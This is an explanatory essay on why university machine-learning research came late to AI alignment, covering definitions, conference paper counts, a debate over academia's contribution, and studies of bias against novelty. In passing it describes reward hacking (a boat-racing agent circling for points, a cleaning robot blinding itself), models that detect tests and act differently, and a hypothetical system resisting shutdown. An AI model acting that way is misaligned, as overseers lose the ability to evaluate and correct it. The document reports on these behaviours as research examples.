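# Why academic machine learning was slow to take up alignment research

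## Alignment research and the institutions of academic machine learning

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend, including when the systems are highly capable. A small nonprofit took up the subject in the 2000s, and teams at a few companies followed in the 2010s. People in the field usually say that university researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, mostly came later. Whether and why they did depends on what counts as alignment research and on how university researchers come to work on a topic.

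The boat-racing video game CoastRunners provides a simple example of the problem. Players earn points by hitting targets along the course, though most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how researchers at the company trained a program to play the game by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward. They used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a well-run race. Instead of finishing the course, the program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and steered the boat in circles there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It scored about 20% higher on average than human players. The learning method had worked correctly, but the researchers had given the program the wrong objective.

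*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) traces the worry behind alignment research back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that people should be sure "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) restated worries about AI as five problems that were closer to experiments researchers could run. It illustrated them with a robot that cleans offices. The first two problems come from a bad objective. A robot rewarded only for tidiness may knock over a vase on its way (a side effect) or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess (reward hacking). The third, scalable oversight, arises when the designer knows what is wanted but can't check often, since nobody will answer a question about every stray object on every desk. The last two can arise even when the objective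 is sound. The robot may do harm while it learns, by trying a wet mop on an electrical outlet (the problem of safe exploration), or after it has learned, by carrying office habits onto a factory floor (the problem of robustness to distributional shift).

### Alignment and its neighbours

AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines a safe system as one that is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". Alignment in the narrow sense does not cover misuse, because a model that helps a criminal write malware is unsafe but still does what its user intends.

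Robustness overlaps with both. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as staying reliable under non-ideal conditions, and adds that it is often necessary for safety but not sufficient. In that sense, a boat program that circled its lagoon just as well on a noisy screen would be robust but still misaligned. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, instead call a system robust when it continues to behave "as intended" across many circumstances, which makes the intention part of the definition. Machine learning researchers already had a large literature on robustness by 2016, as Amodei and colleagues acknowledged, so someone who counts that literature as alignment research will date the start of alignment research at universities much earlier than someone who does not.

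Researchers in AI ethics start from the harms that deployed systems cause now and the question of whose values a system serves. They study cases in which a system can cause harm even when it does exactly what its developer intended. For example, a bank may get the loan-scoring model it asked for, and the model may still repeat decades of discrimination in the bank's records. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) studied co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics. They sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 by keyword and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. This figure probably overstates the split, because about half of the authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

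Even alignment researchers use the word "alignment" for different things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, separate three senses. "Task reliability" means that a system does the job its users give it. "Social judiciousness" means that its deployment does not create or worsen bad social trends, which is close to AI ethics. "Takeover avoidance" concerns very capable future systems that might pursue outcomes people do not want and resist correction. These goals can conflict. Training a chatbot to state fewer falsehoods makes it more reliable, but a researcher worried about takeover may object because the training also makes the system more competent without improving its aims.

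The phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among people worried about AI takeover, according to Jha and colleagues, and only later spread more widely. Its everyday meaning has since moved much closer to task reliability. Casper and colleagues note that scientists still do not know what coherent goals, if any, current systems have, so in practice much research just tries to make AI behave as intended. A search for "alignment" in paper titles will find far more papers from 2025 than from 2015, partly because the use of the word has changed.

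### How academic machine learning works

In most sciences, researchers discuss work at conferences before a journal publishes it. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) explains that computer science conferences instead review full papers, that publication there is final, and that researchers often rank the leading conferences level with journals or above them. The most important in machine learning are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each held once a year with a fixed deadline. The field also has journals, which accept papers on a rolling schedule. NeurIPS now includes some journal papers in its programme, with 88 in 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026).

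At ICML 2026, for example, 17,886 reviewers read 24,661 submissions. Some reviewers were volunteers recruited by the organisers, and others were authors required to review because they had submitted papers. An area chair oversaw each paper, led the reviewers' discussion and recommended a decision, and more senior chairs settled borderline cases. The conference accepted 26.6% of the papers. The main track asked for new methods, empirical findings and theory. A much smaller track, with 743 submissions, took position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do. ICML added that track only in 2024, so for most of the period in question an essay on why advanced AI might be hard to control had no obvious place at ICML.

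Reviewing is unpaid, and there is a lot of it. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, when it had 21,921 technical reviewers (*Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). Submissions reached 30,709 in 2026, and Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei estimate in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) that reviewing them took 184,000 hours, at about three reviews per paper and two hours per review. ICLR has responded by limiting each author to 20 submissions for 2027, with a tighter rule for authors who have never published at a major venue.

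The first alignment researchers faced much smaller conferences. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) reports that ICLR had roughly 490 submissions in 2017 and 19,525 in 2026. Complaints about overloaded reviewers in 2026 are therefore weak evidence about what happened to a paper ten years earlier.

Most authors also post their papers on a public server, usually arXiv, before or during review. These preprints reach readers months before the conference, and a rejected paper can still become well known. Acceptance still matters because hiring and promotion committees look at it.

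In the United States, a PhD student in computer science usually spends five or six years with one supervisor, on topics the supervisor knows and can pay for. Much of the money comes from grants. A professor submits a proposal to a public agency such as the National Science Foundation, which asks other researchers to judge it, and a successful proposal pays for students and equipment for a few years. Graduates who want a faculty post apply with their papers and letters from established researchers. A new assistant professor then has about six years to earn tenure, a permanent appointment. Senior colleagues vote on it after reading letters from specialists at other universities, and a candidate they turn down normally has to leave. University researchers are formally free to choose their topics, but at nearly every stage they need the approval of people already established in neighbouring ones.

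### Companies and nonprofits

A company team needs the approval of its managers, who fund the work from investment or revenue and can start or end a line of research within a week. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, reports that DeepMind and OpenAI gave researchers wide freedom in their earlier years but restricted what staff could publish from about 2022, as both companies turned research into products. One former OpenAI employee described policy, communications and legal staff combing through papers for unflattering implications. This is a single anonymous account, though it fits the commercial incentive.

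A nonprofit has to persuade donors, often only a few. The largest in this field is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has committed more than $205 million since January 2024 to work on what it calls transformative AI, some of it at universities. Nonprofit researchers can publish on their own sites or on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the alignment discussion takes place. With no referees or deadlines, they can publish faster, but their work doesn't get the outside checking that a conference would require.

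### A short chronology

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published a thought experiment in 2003 about a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, because its objective includes nothing else. For the next ten years, people outside machine learning did most of the work on alignment.

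Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, changed that somewhat when he began to warn publicly about losing control of AI in 2013. In the spring of 2014, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark signed a newspaper article on the danger. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out a few months later. In 2015, thousands of people, including many AI researchers, signed an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial.

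*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, appeared in June 2016. It described MIRI's work as "at a more philosophical level" and not focused much on modern machine learning, and it argued that accidents could be discussed productively without invoking superintelligence. The same year, Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which brought alignment research into a leading computer science department. Acceptance was not immediate. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe" until quite recently.

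Language models then changed what alignment researchers could study. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the network design behind these models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it in 2018. By early 2022 OpenAI was tuning its models on people's ratings of their answers. Its researchers explained why in the vocabulary of alignment research, writing that untuned models could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful, and so were "not aligned with their users". OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anyone could now produce real examples of a problem that had previously been illustrated with a hypothetical cleaning robot.

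By 2026 alignment was an ordinary research topic. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the Singapore document, including professors, company researchers and government officials. One problem on their agenda is that some systems can now detect when they are being tested and behave differently, which undermines the test. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, called safety a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students. Yet Transformer also reports that companies and nonprofits do a growing share of the work, so universities took up the subject while their own share of it was shrinking.

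### The question and the proposed answers

If universities did come late, the causal question is what held them back, when nonprofits and some company teams had heard the same arguments and acted on them. The candidate explanations are these:

- Researchers who judge other people's work mark down new ideas relative to equally good familiar ones.
- Conference reviewers rejected alignment papers, or authors expected them to and never submitted.
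- Public agencies paid for little alignment research, so professors could not support students to do it.
- A career that depends on a steady run of accepted papers favours topics with established benchmarks and quick results.
- Choosing alignment could cost a young researcher a job, tenure or standing.
- University groups lacked the computing power, or the access to models, that the most relevant experiments needed.
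- Most researchers thought the problem was distant, unreal or impossible to make progress on, and worked on something else.

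## Whether universities were slow, and compared with whom

The complaint that universities were slow can mean that they started alignment research later than companies and nonprofits, that they gave it a smaller share of their effort than those organizations did, or that they gave it less than it deserved. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false.

Whether universities were late depends on when each kind of institution began sustained alignment work, with the same definition of that work applied to all. Universities clearly started after nonprofits. MIRI's predecessor had existed for sixteen years when Russell founded his centre at Berkeley in 2016. Universities started barely later than companies, since *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, also from 2016, had authors from both. If universities lagged behind companies, it was in how fast the subject spread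 beyond a few groups, which founding dates don't measure.

Universities publish more than companies on almost everything, so comparing their effort on safety requires looking at safety papers as a share of each side's total output, not just at raw counts. Nonprofits founded to do alignment research make a poor comparison because they spend nearly all their effort on it, and nobody expects a computer science department to do the same.

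Whether universities did less than the problem deserved is partly a value judgment, so people who accept the same publication counts can still disagree. The answer depends on how likely and how bad the harm is, how far extra research would reduce it, and what the researchers would otherwise have done. Someone who expects advanced AI to threaten human survival may find it scandalous that only a twelfth of machine learning papers deal with safety. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, worry instead that the growth of AI safety has drawn attention away from harms that AI systems already do to Black people.

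### Safety papers at the main conferences

ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 55,794 papers between 2019 and 2026. A language model that read every title and abstract labelled 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety papers. The yearly figures rise steeply:

| Conference year | Safety share | Safety papers out of all accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 of 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 of 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 of 4,674 |
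| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 of 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 of 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 of 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 of 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 of 11,979 |

The missing NeurIPS papers probably make little difference to the last row, because safety research has made up a similar share of the papers at each of the three conferences. That share rose most sharply in 2024, the first year for which all three submission deadlines fell after ChatGPT's release.

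The model assigned each paper to one of four classes: safety of advanced systems, including misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The borders are fuzzy. A paper on reducing a chatbot's false statements could be classed as reliability, though many researchers would call it alignment. Because the model sees only the abstract, it will also miss a safety motive mentioned later in the paper, and it may count a paper as safety research when the abstract mentions safety only because the topic was popular. The classes do not measure how much a paper bears on the gravest risks. Language models judged that poorly, and people sometimes disagreed about it.

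The estimates for the early years are uncertain because they rest on few papers. If the classifier missed nine papers in 2019, the true share was twice the reported one, but still only 0.7%, so an error of that size would not change the conclusion. The bigger omission is work that never reached a conference, such as blog posts, reports and unsubmitted preprints.

The papers are also unevenly spread across the subject. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of them, and methods for training models to behave as intended account for another 457. Only 34 deal mainly with scheming and deception by AI systems, and nine with control, which means preventing harm from a system even if it is misaligned. Someone concerned chiefly with AI takeover could reasonably say that most of the 8.3% for 2026 is about something else.

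None of this separates universities from companies, since both publish at these conferences. Google DeepMind's name appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51, which together make up at most about a tenth of the total. A search of the papers' affiliations and acknowledgments for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders found a link in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 with retrievable text.

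That leaves 4 papers in 2019 and 804 in 2026 by authors with no detected link to the organisations that built the field, a rise from about 0.15% to nearly 7% of all accepted papers. Not all of these authors are academics, because the list does not cover every company. Some of the linked papers came from universities, because the list includes Mila, a Montreal institute where university professors work, and charities that pay for university research. The search also missed an estimated tenth of affiliations. These errors are much too small to account for the increase. Very little work from outside the dedicated organisations reached these conferences in 2019, but such work accounts for most of the recent growth.

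Silva and Oduro's own count gives almost the same curve. They classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, adding AAAI (a general AI conference), three conferences on language processing and three on ethics. Safety papers made up 0.5% in 2020, 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent counts would give, because both counts include the same three large conferences, use models from the same developer, DeepSeek, and sort papers into nearly the same four classes, so they could share the same mistakes.

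Silva and Oduro tested their labels by running a second model from another developer on a sample. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. They agreed less often, 85% of the time, on whether that concern was a main goal of the paper or a side note. Cohen's kappa for this second question, which corrects for agreement by luck and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.46. One author then read the 30 papers in the sample on which the models disagreed on the first question. In 18 cases the study's main model was wrong, each time by including a paper it should have excluded. A later step removed many papers of this kind. The share rose in parallel whether measured before or after that step, so the rise doesn't depend on how strict the filter was.

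The same data show that the ten conferences accepted 318 papers on AI ethics and 34 on AI safety in 2020. Ethics papers kept a share of 5% to 7% throughout, and safety papers overtook them only in 2025. Academic AI researchers were publishing a sizeable literature on harm from AI well before they took much interest in misalignment, so a general indifference to harm can't explain the delay.

### Wider definitions of safety

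Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who counted robustness, uncertainty and formal verification as safety. They could match 4,317 papers. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety papers, Silva and Oduro's classifier put only 27% in its own safety class. It put another 31% in reliability and 32% in general machine learning. The two teams agreed more often on ethics, where 81% of the labels matched.

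Yet their overall shares are similar. Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 purely safety papers among 102,329, or 2.8%, and Silva and Oduro found 3.1% in their collection. Roytburg and Miller's wider definition did not produce a larger share, partly because they first filtered papers by keyword and did not yet have the NeurIPS and ICML proceedings for 2025, the year when safety papers were most common. Two researchers could therefore both cite "about 3%" while referring to largely different papers.

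Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, deliberately chose a wide definition of AI safety. In November 2023 they searched two large research databases for AI papers containing words that begin with "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed references from 11 influential papers. From 2,783 candidates they kept 383 that had a clear safety motive and general relevance. The number of these papers per year grew from 2016 onwards.

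The largest group of papers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review dealt with noise and outliers in data, such as classifiers that fail when some training images are mislabelled. The rarest of the eight kinds of risk they distinguished was "undesirable behavior", which included whether a system would let people correct it and what an agent might do if it could rewrite its own code. They conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer. If they are right, universities were hardly late, having worked on reliability for decades.

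Their evidence shows that academics did a lot of safety work in this wide sense. It cannot show how academics compared with nonprofits, because the search left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum (a related site for technical posts) and most preprints. The same two researchers ran into this problem again when they compared safety and ethics in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026). For ethics, they took every paper from the two main conferences. They explain that no peer-reviewed conference is devoted to AI safety alone, so they added papers from 35 well-known safety labs and individual researchers.

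Starting from known organisations creates a different distortion. A bibliography of safety research from 2016 to 2020 was compiled by asking safety organisations what they had published and following references in review articles. It included a 2019 paper on robust image recognition by Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student, and co-authors at DeepMind. It left out another of Hendrycks's robustness papers from the same year, which had four times as many citations but no DeepMind authors. After a reader pointed this out, the compilers added the second paper, though they doubted that either belonged. A list made this way will tend to make it appear that safety organisations do most of the safety research.

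The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. Its staff trained a model to find anything "in the ballpark" of AI safety in a database of hundreds of millions of articles. *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. Newer ETO figures imply a slightly higher share, just under 3%, between 2019 and 2024. The country shares in its research almanac imply about 56,000 safety articles in those years. For the same period, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, about 10% of AI research, which implies some 2 million AI articles in total.

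ETO found more than twenty times as many safety papers as the three-conference count. Its share is lower, at 2% or 3% compared with 8.3% at the big conferences, because its total is also vastly larger, not because it defines safety more widely. That total includes every English-language article in which someone used machine learning to read X-rays or forecast crop yields, and most of those authors had no particular reason to write about safety.

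Growth also looks very different under the two definitions. Under ETO's wide definition, the United States already had a substantial field in 2019, and yearly output by authors at American institutions grew at an ordinary pace, rising by 66% by 2024. Under the narrow definition, the field hardly existed at the three conferences in 2019, but the number of safety papers there rose about fortyfold over the same period, from 9 to 370.

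Universities dominate ETO's almanac. Carnegie Mellon leads the list of producers with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588. Google, with 363, and Microsoft, with 326, are the only companies in the top ten. The exact order deserves little weight, since ETO had named Google first among the biggest producers a year earlier, before it improved its data on authors' employers. The universities' lead is not very surprising, because they write most research papers on almost any subject.

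### Universities and companies side by side

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a fair comparison of effort. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) and five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). A language model identified 795 papers on safety and reliability from the universities and 383 from the companies.

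Working out the shares takes some care. Strauss and colleagues also list 6,104 university papers and 2,157 company papers under the heading "All Generative AI". Dividing by those numbers would give safety shares of 13.0% and 17.8%. But the four figures add up to exactly 9,439, the size of the whole collection, so the row labelled "all" must exclude the safety papers. The correct totals are 6,104 + 795 = 6,899 for the universities and 2,157 + 383 = 2,540 for the companies. The shares are then:

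- universities: 795 / 6,899 = 11.5%
- companies: 383 / 2,540 = 15.1%

Strauss and colleagues' own figures for the share of papers on safety are 12% for universities and 16% for companies. They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets half a paper. The universities' share was about a quarter smaller, but they produced twice as many safety papers as the companies. The difference in share is real, but these figures hardly suggest that professors ignored a problem companies were working on.

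The six universities are among the strongest in the field, and Berkeley has Russell's centre, so the average computer science department probably did less. The category also includes work on bias, which is much more prominent at the universities, while the companies concentrate on alignment and on testing models before release. A count of alignment papers alone would probably show a larger gap in the companies' favour.

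Citations favour the companies more strongly. Across all their work on generative AI, the company papers averaged 78 citations and the university papers 22. In safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations than any of the six universities. The data understate OpenAI's total because they omit the roughly 13,000 citations of its 2022 paper on training language models with human ratings.

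ETO's almanac shows that only some companies have this lead. Google's safety articles averaged 200 citations each, against 90 for Carnegie Mellon and 84 for Berkeley. IBM's averaged 45 and Amazon's 59, below all four leading American universities. Part of the advantage may come from the models a few companies build, since anyone who uses a famous model is likely to cite the paper that describes it. Citations are therefore better evidence of who set the agenda than of who did the best research or started first.

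### Leech's case that academia was already contributing

In the 2010s, people who wanted more alignment research often pointed out how few people did it. The career advice group 80,000 Hours estimated in 2017 that fewer than 100 people worldwide were working on making AI safe. Gavin Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, argued that such figures left out most of the relevant work. Leech, then a doctoral student, was writing for members of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The movement supported much of the early work on alignment, and Leech called that work "EA safety".

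EA safety was small even compared with one academic subfield. The argument is that some research that makes AI systems more capable also makes present systems safer. For example, a robot that can cope with an unfamiliar room is both more useful and less dangerous. Some research on the safety of present systems will in turn help with far more capable ones. Since academia is enormous, even a small overlap at each step could produce as much useful work as the dedicated groups were doing.

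To estimate the amount, Leech began with 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. The relevant fraction of their work is

SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

where C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities and S the share that goes into short-term safety. CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also serves short-term safety, and SL the fraction of short-term safety work that also serves long-term safety. Leech then counted each unit of this work as 80% less effective than research aimed directly at the long-term problem.

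Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Suppose there are 90,000 academics, C is 80%, S is 5%, CS is 5%, and SL is 10%. Then SR is 0.4% + 0.5% = 0.9%, or 810 people, who count as 162 after the 80% discount. By comparison, a thorough review of the dedicated field in 2019 covered about 110 researchers. But if only 1% of short-term safety work carries over to the long-term problem, rather than 10%, the 162 falls to 16. Nobody has measured that fraction, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. Leech warned readers not to trust the model's averages.

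Leech also named academic work that alignment researchers later built on, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers a person's goals from their behavior. Another example is TAMER, a method for training a program through a person's approval and disapproval, which was published in 2009, years before OpenAI's work on human ratings. Stanford's Center for AI Safety worked on many of the same topics without mentioning alignment.

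Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who later led the nonprofit Redwood Research, replied that the discount should be larger. He thought that alignment probably needed "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else would rarely help with its core problems. He gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, and guessed that EA safety did about 70% of the work, weighted by value. He also argued from Leech's own examples, which included nine academic contributions from two decades and two from EA safety in a single year that seemed more important. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones that had come to mind.

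The disagreement is about whether research has to aim at the problem to be useful. Formal verification, a respected academic field, is a good test case. Its researchers prove that programs meet written specifications. Leech's argument suggests that better proof methods will eventually help with alignment. Another commenter objected that nobody can yet write a specification for "doesn't manipulate us", so there is nothing to prove a program against. Writing that specification is the hard part, and people who have never thought about the problem are unlikely to do it by accident. The researcher Vojta Kovařík guessed that working without the risk in mind might make research 10% less useful, but would not have been very surprised by 98%. With the invented numbers above, a 98% reduction would leave the equivalent of 16 people.

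A commenter who mostly sided with Shlegeris granted that work in neighbouring fields made AI safety less neglected than it looked, but doubted that this mattered much, because nearly every neglected problem has a large related academic field. Thousands of biologists study animals, for example, and some of their findings bear on animal welfare, but few people would conclude that animal welfare gets plenty of attention. Leech replied that the ranking of causes would stay the same if they all gained equally from such work, but that safety researchers still needed to know how much help to expect. The post had in any case called AI safety highly neglected relative to its importance. Leech later wrote of the post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound".

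In the post, Leech estimated that perhaps a third of EA safety took place at universities, but counted that work only as EA safety to avoid double counting. Shlegeris's figure of 70% for EA safety therefore does not mean that universities did only 30%. If a third of that 70% was also university work, the universities' total share could be as high as half. This estimate relies on two rough guesses, and some of the remaining 30% may belong to companies. But much of the 2020 argument over "academia" was about a community and its outlook, and that community already had members in university departments.

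### Where the delay is real

Universities were late to alignment research, if alignment is defined as work that sets out to keep very capable systems from pursuing the wrong goals. Nonprofits had started long before, and in 2019 the three main conferences accepted nine safety papers of any kind, four of which had no detected link to the dedicated organisations. Part of the early shortfall arose because few academics had a capable chatbot to study in 2019. About 40% of the safety papers since 2019 concern training language models to behave, attacking them to find weaknesses, or building safeguards around them. The lack of chatbots does not explain the shortfall in more theoretical work, which did not need them.

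If safety includes robustness, reliability and explanation, universities were not slow. They were doing such work before most alignment organisations existed, and they still produce most of it.

Universities were behind companies in influence and somewhat behind in share of effort, at least among leading institutions from 2020 onward. No similar comparison covers earlier years, when the supposed delay was longest. Whether universities did less than the problem deserved depends on how serious the risk is, which paper counts can't measure. Leech and Shlegeris disagreed about how much academics had contributed, but both thought, based on their view of the risk, that alignment needed more people.

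## Bias against novelty: what it means and what the evidence shows

One possible reason academic machine learning started late on alignment is that scientists in every field treat new ideas harshly. Bias against novelty means that new work gets a lower score, a lower chance of acceptance or a smaller reward than equally good familiar work. It is hard to establish whether new and familiar work are equally good.

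Rejecting a paper on a new idea shows bias against novelty only if the same reviewer would have accepted a paper on an old idea that was just as sound, just as far from the reviewer's own work and just as speculative. Suppose that in 2014 a reviewer rejected a paper arguing that a capable AI system might resist being switched off. The reviewer may have found a gap in the argument. New ideas often fail, since few people have tested them, so even a perfect judge of quality might give them lower scores on average. The topic may also have been unfamiliar to the reviewer, perhaps a specialist in speech recognition, even though other people had written about it for years. Or the reviewer may have disliked speculation and would have rejected any paper without an experiment or a proof.

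The remedies also differ. A conference can find a better-matched reviewer when the first is unfamiliar with the work, and authors can run an experiment when reviewers dislike speculation. If new ideas are worse on average, there may be nothing to fix.

Researchers in metascience, the empirical study of how science works, make that comparison across large numbers of papers or proposals, because they can't make it from individual rejections. To do this, they need to score each paper or proposal numerically for novelty. Most start from the theory that a new idea is usually a new combination of old ones.

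### Scoring a paper by its references

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, looked for new combinations in reference lists. They treated each journal as a body of knowledge and calculated a paper's score in four steps:

1. List the journals that the paper cites and form every possible pair.
2. Keep only the new pairs, meaning those that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together.
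3. For each new pair, compare the two journals' co-citation profiles. A journal's profile records how many papers in the previous three years cited it alongside each other journal. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two profiles have the same proportions and 0 when the journals have no partners in common.
4. Subtract each similarity from 1 and add up the results.

In symbols, with the sum running over the new pairs only:

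novelty = Σ (1 − cosine similarity)

Wang and colleagues give a small invented example. Nobody has yet cited journals J1 and J2 together. Papers have cited J1 alongside three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and J2 alongside the same three 6, 2 and 3 times. If those were the only other journals, the cosine similarity would be

(3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) / (√(3² + 0² + 5²) × √(6² + 2² + 3²)) = 33 / (5.83 × 7) = 0.81

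The new pair would then add only 0.19 to the score, because J1 and J2 already share most of their partners, which makes pairing them less novel.

Their real example is a 2004 paper by Winfried Denk and Heinz Horstmann, who put a cutting device inside an electron microscope. The microscope scans the surface of a block of tissue, the cutter shaves off a thin slice, and the microscope scans the next layer. Both instruments already existed, but the combination was new, and it helped revive the hope of mapping the brain's wiring. The paper cites 19 indexed journals, which make 19 × 18 / 2 = 171 pairs. Nine of them were new, and their distances add up as follows:

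0.69 + 0.72 + 0.56 + 0.74 + 0.73 + 0.36 + 0.76 + 0.50 + 0.74 ≈ 5.79

(The rounded terms give 5.80.) This score puts the paper in the top 1% of its field for novelty.

All nine pairs join *Nature Materials* to another journal, mostly in biology. *Nature Materials* had only started in 2002, so hardly anyone had yet had time to cite it alongside a neuroscience journal. Denk and Horstmann's paper was inventive, but the method picked it out partly by luck, because the paper would have scored zero if they had built the same microscope and not cited *Nature Materials*.

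### How novel papers fared

Wang and colleagues scored 661,643 research articles from 2001, in all fields. About 89% contained no new pair, and more than half of the others contained just one. They called a paper highly novel if it scored in the top 1% of its subject category, and moderately novel if it had at least one new pair but scored below that. They then compared both groups with papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, number of references, number of authors and international collaboration:

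| Outcome, relative to papers with no new pair | Moderately novel | Highly novel |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of being in the top 1% by citations after 2 years | 19% lower | 25% lower |
| The same after 15 years | 13% higher | 57% higher |
| Odds of being in the top 1% by citations from the home field, after 15 years | 10% lower | no clear difference |
| The same for citations from other fields | 37% higher | 95% higher |
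| Impact factor of the journal | 10% lower | 17% lower |

Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds of being among the most-cited 1%, which means a chance of roughly 1.6 in 100 rather than about 1 in 100. They also had 15% higher odds of being among the least-cited 10%.

This is a case of delayed recognition, in which a paper gathers most of its citations years after publication. Highly novel papers trailed other papers in citations for two years, were about level in the third and led from the fourth. Within their own field, they trailed for about seven years and never took the lead. Denk and Horstmann's paper did not enter the top 1% of biology papers by citations until 2012.

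The "bias" in the study's title is in the numbers that committees use. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations in a year to its papers from the previous two years, so it only counts citations soon after publication, when novel papers do worst. A hiring committee that relies on impact factors and recent citations will therefore tend to undervalue a candidate with novel work, even if nobody on the committee dislikes new ideas.

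The data don't include reviewers' decisions, so novel papers may have appeared in lower-ranked journals because leading ones rejected them or because their authors never submitted to leading ones. Wang and colleagues also had no direct measure of quality, but they argue that quality alone can't produce this pattern, since poor papers would not succeed later and good ones would not start slowly. This argument is persuasive about the delay but less so about novel work in general, because the sample contains only published papers. If journals held novel manuscripts to a higher standard, the published ones would be unusually good, and their later success would be weak evidence about the rejected ones.

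### An experiment with grant proposals

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) turned a real grant competition into an experiment on how evaluators treat new ideas. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on diseases of the hormone system and received 150. Each of 142 accomplished researchers at the school then scored 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10 for likely impact, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. The evaluators worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals.

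A librarian described each proposal with standard medical keywords, about twelve on average. Boudreau and colleagues measured a proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never occurred together in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They also compared each proposal's keywords with those of the evaluator's own publications to measure how far the topic was from the evaluator's expertise. This let them distinguish ideas that were new to the literature from ideas that were only unfamiliar to the evaluator.

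Evaluators gave higher scores to work that was further from their own expertise. Those who had never published on the disease area gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had, and the most distant evaluators scored about one point higher than the closest. Evaluators were assigned at random, so the distance itself must have caused the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice more flaws. They found little sign that evaluators were protecting their own field, since scores changed smoothly with distance and did not drop suddenly for direct rivals.

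This counts against the view that alignment was taken up slowly because reviewers didn't know the subject. But all the evaluators were medical researchers at one institution, and a specialist in image recognition may be much less familiar with philosophical arguments about AI than a heart surgeon is with research on hormones.

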